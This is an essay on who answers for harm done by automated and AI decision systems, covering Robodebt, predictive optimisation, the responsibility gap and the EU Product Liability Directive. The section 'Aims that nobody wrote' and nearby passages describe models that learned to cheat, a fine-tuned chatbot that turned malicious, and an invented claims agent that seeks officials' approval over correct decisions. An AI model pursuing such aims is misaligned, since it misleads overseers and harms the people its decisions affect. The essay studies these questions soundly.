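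Specific people made the choices, but identifying them was slow and expensive. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the inquiry received over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading officials preparing the Cabinet submission and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, and too little admissible evidence to prosecute the two. Once officials conceal what they know about a defect, "unintentional" no longer fully describes the case, even if nobody wanted to accuse innocent people.

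Australia may be repeating the mistake. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reported in November 2026 on a study by the Centre for Public Integrity, a research body. The government uses a program to decide how much home care older people receive. According to the study, the program often underestimates their needs, and the staff who assess them are not allowed to correct its results. Engineers can fix the formula, but only managers can change the rule against correcting its results. If they keep the rule, staff will be unable to correct the results of the next fault either. At the time of the article, the government had not said when it would publish draft rules for automated decisions, although its public consultation ended in January 2025.

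### Predictions as grounds for decisions

An institution can make a mistake similar to Robodebt's with a system that learns, although Robodebt's program predicted nothing. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue this in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and making decisions about them based on those predictions. For example, a court might hold a defendant in jail because a program expects him to reoffend. They argue that such systems fail by the standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their developers claim to meet, and that redesigning the systems does not easily fix this. They conclude that developers should have to show that a system does no harm before anyone uses it.

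One of their reasons is that an accurate prediction doesn't determine the best decision. Suppose a program correctly predicts that 60 of 100 new claimants at the benefits agency will be overpaid at some point because they misunderstand the rules. The agency could withhold all 100 claimants' payments until it has checked every detail, which would prevent all 60 overpayments but leave 100 households without money in the meantime. It could instead send each claimant a clear letter, which might prevent 40 overpayments. Even a perfect prediction of who will be overpaid can't settle which option is better, and an agency that buys the program for its accuracy may never compare them.

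The argument is less convincing as a case against all such systems. Officials who work without a program also make predictions, usually without writing them down, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes a milder approach, a series of questions to help people decide whether a prediction is a legitimate basis for the decision and whether the data suit it. The agency could refuse a program after answering them, but not if it treats every problem as a defect for the engineers to correct.

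### "It was a bug"

Blaming the code can also protect the people who wrote it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done with computers. One is *many hands*, the difficulty of saying who is responsible when many people contribute to a system. Another is the treatment of *bugs* as unavoidable, which lets developers dismiss any particular one. A third is the use of the *computer as scapegoat*, as if it had done wrong by itself. The last is *ownership without liability*, under which companies profit from software they own without answering for the damage it does. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, applied her account to machine learning.

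Even when a bug did cause the harm, how good an excuse it is depends on whether ordinary care would have found it. A short program could have detected the open internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests, so that fault was clearly avoidable. The compiler fault in Claude's servers was far harder to find, so missing it was more excusable.

Machine learning makes the excuse more tempting because some mistakes are normal. When the agency's program wrongly flags 4,950 honest claimants, or 5 percent of them, its makers can excuse each mistake by saying that no model is perfect. That wouldn't excuse the total if the agency had decided beforehand to tolerate only 2 percent, or 1,980 people. The program would then clearly be defective, and whoever approved its release would have to explain that decision.

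Many organisations haven't settled who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a 2026 Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. Asked who should answer for a serious mistake by an AI system, about a quarter chose the employee using it, about a quarter that employee's manager, and about a quarter the company's risk team. About 10 percent blamed the supplier, and about 10 percent were unsure. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports a survey in which only 34 percent of top executives said it was consistently clear who in their company makes decisions about AI. Among board members, who are further from the work, the figure was 53 percent.

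A case in the Entrepreneur article shows why they disagree. An employee of a large American retailer used AI to automate emails to customers. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the program sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The employee wrote the instructions, but somebody else had presumably let the program send emails without a limit, at about 50 a minute, and somebody had decided that the emails didn't need to be checked.

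The evidence on whether people use AI as a scapegoat is mixed. Kropp thinks that people who treat AI as a colleague shift responsibility onto it. Yet Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes research in which people assigned a human more of the responsibility for a mistake when that person had worked with an AI system rather than another human, even when they were judging themselves. Both could be true, since people may check a machine's work less carefully and still take the blame. That would be bad for the official who has to approve 1,000 decisions a day, and the operator of Uber's test car was in much the same position.

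### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible. We normally hold the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. But if a machine keeps learning, they can't in principle predict its behaviour, and Matthias concludes that we can't fairly hold them responsible for it. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society faces a *responsibility gap* that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

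The argument relies on a common account of blame. Philosophers usually blame a person only if they contributed to the harm, could have foreseen it and were free to act otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that computers can complicate each condition, for instance by obscuring the link between a person's action and its outcome. Matthias's point is mostly about foresight and control.

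A common reply is that makers can be responsible without foreseeing each mistake. Suppose a program decides 100,000 claims a year, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being decided wrongly. Nobody can predict which claimants will get wrong decisions, but the makers can expect about 100 such decisions a year, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. They know enough to decide whether to release the program, and they are responsible for that decision even if they aren't responsible for any single error. Similarly, we hold the owner of a dangerous dog responsible even if he couldn't have predicted whom it would bite.

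Other philosophers reply that responsibility can be assigned in advance. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely, so it acts only because a person lets it, and that person can accept responsibility as a condition of letting it act. The agency could name an official who will answer for every payment the program stops. This ensures that somebody is responsible, but it may not be fair, since an official who can't inspect the program or switch it off would only be a more convenient scapegoat.

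These replies leave part of the gap open, because they work only when the makers know what kind of mistake to expect. Before Betley and co-authors published their experiment in 2025, a company that fine-tuned a chatbot on insecure code could hardly have foreseen that the chatbot might suggest poisoning a husband. Companies have now been warned of this risk. The gap therefore closes for each kind of error once researchers describe it, although new systems may keep producing new kinds.

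### Aims that nobody wrote

*Alignment* researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Some object to calling a model's unwanted aims a bug, because no line of code contains them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. People write the training program, but nobody understands the numbers it sets well enough to read a model's aims from them.

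An unwanted aim can arise without a mistake in the program or the objective. In an invented case, an agency trains an agent on 10,000 old claims and gives it one point for each correct decision. Officials approved every correct decision in these files and rejected every wrong one. An agent that aims to decide correctly would therefore earn 10,000 points, and so would one that aims to win an official's approval. The code, the objective and the final score are the same for both, so an auditor could not use them to tell which agent the agency had. The two would act differently only in use, when a tired official would approve a wrong decision.

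If the agency has the second agent, it can't delete the aim as it would delete a faulty line. It can retrain the agent, but the new training may teach it to behave well only in the situations the trainers thought of. Experiments on models that had learned to cheat or to write insecure code give this worry some support, because misbehaviour that seemed gone after further training still appeared in other kinds of test.

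The reply is that people still chose how to train these systems. Somebody picked the examples of insecure code that made the models malicious, and OpenAI's staff designed the reward that led ChatGPT to mention goblins, although nobody programmed either behaviour directly. The invented agency also chose its training files, and it could have included some in which officials had approved mistakes. By the classification of errors used for the X-rays, its agent has learned a misleading correlation between correctness and approval.

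Part of the dispute is over what "bug" means. An unwanted aim isn't a bug if the word means a mistake in a line of code, but it can be under the broader definition some researchers use, which includes faults in the data and the training. The more important point is that developers can't yet reliably find and remove such aims before they release a system. The alignment researchers are therefore right that "bug" makes the repair sound too easy. This doesn't excuse the developers, who choose to release models whose aims they can't check.

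### Software as a product

European law avoids much of this dispute because liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on anybody's state of mind. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to make manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Pliauskaite (2024) notes in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that the directive covers AI systems and software that people use online. It excludes free and open-source software unless somebody supplies the software as part of a business.

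A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". The manufacturer's specification is not part of this test, so a program that follows a bad specification exactly can be defective, even though it never fails on a strict reading of the software engineers' standard. Courts must also consider the product's foreseeable uses and the effect of its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

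Suppose an app uses a diabetic woman's readings to learn how much insulin to recommend, and after six months recommends a dangerous dose. She has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anybody was careless. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

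A 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may also help her. According to Mondaq, the court held that a pacemaker from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that that particular device was faulty. The reasoning suits software well, because every customer usually starts with the same copy.

The company might argue that the app was safe when sold and learned the dangerous dose later. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control or to a missing safety update. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If a clinic substantially changed the app without the company's involvement and then put it into service, the clinic would be liable as a manufacturer.

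For the injuries it covers, the directive closes most of Matthias's gap, since a manufacturer may owe compensation for a mistake it could not have predicted. The gap partly reopens because a company has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available up to the time the product left its control. This defence might succeed for a company that met a wholly new kind of misbehaviour, but it would be much harder to prove once researchers had published a description of that misbehaviour. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and may exclude it for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies this.

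The directive would do little for people like Robodebt's victims. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover a false debt or a stopped payment in itself, so a claimant could recover the money only if the loss resulted from a harm that is covered, such as diagnosed depression caused by the program. The directive also applies only to products supplied or used in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude a program that a public agency writes for itself. The claimant would have to rely on national law and appeal against the decision. Robodebt's victims could also appeal, but the department kept sending notices after tribunals had ruled against it.
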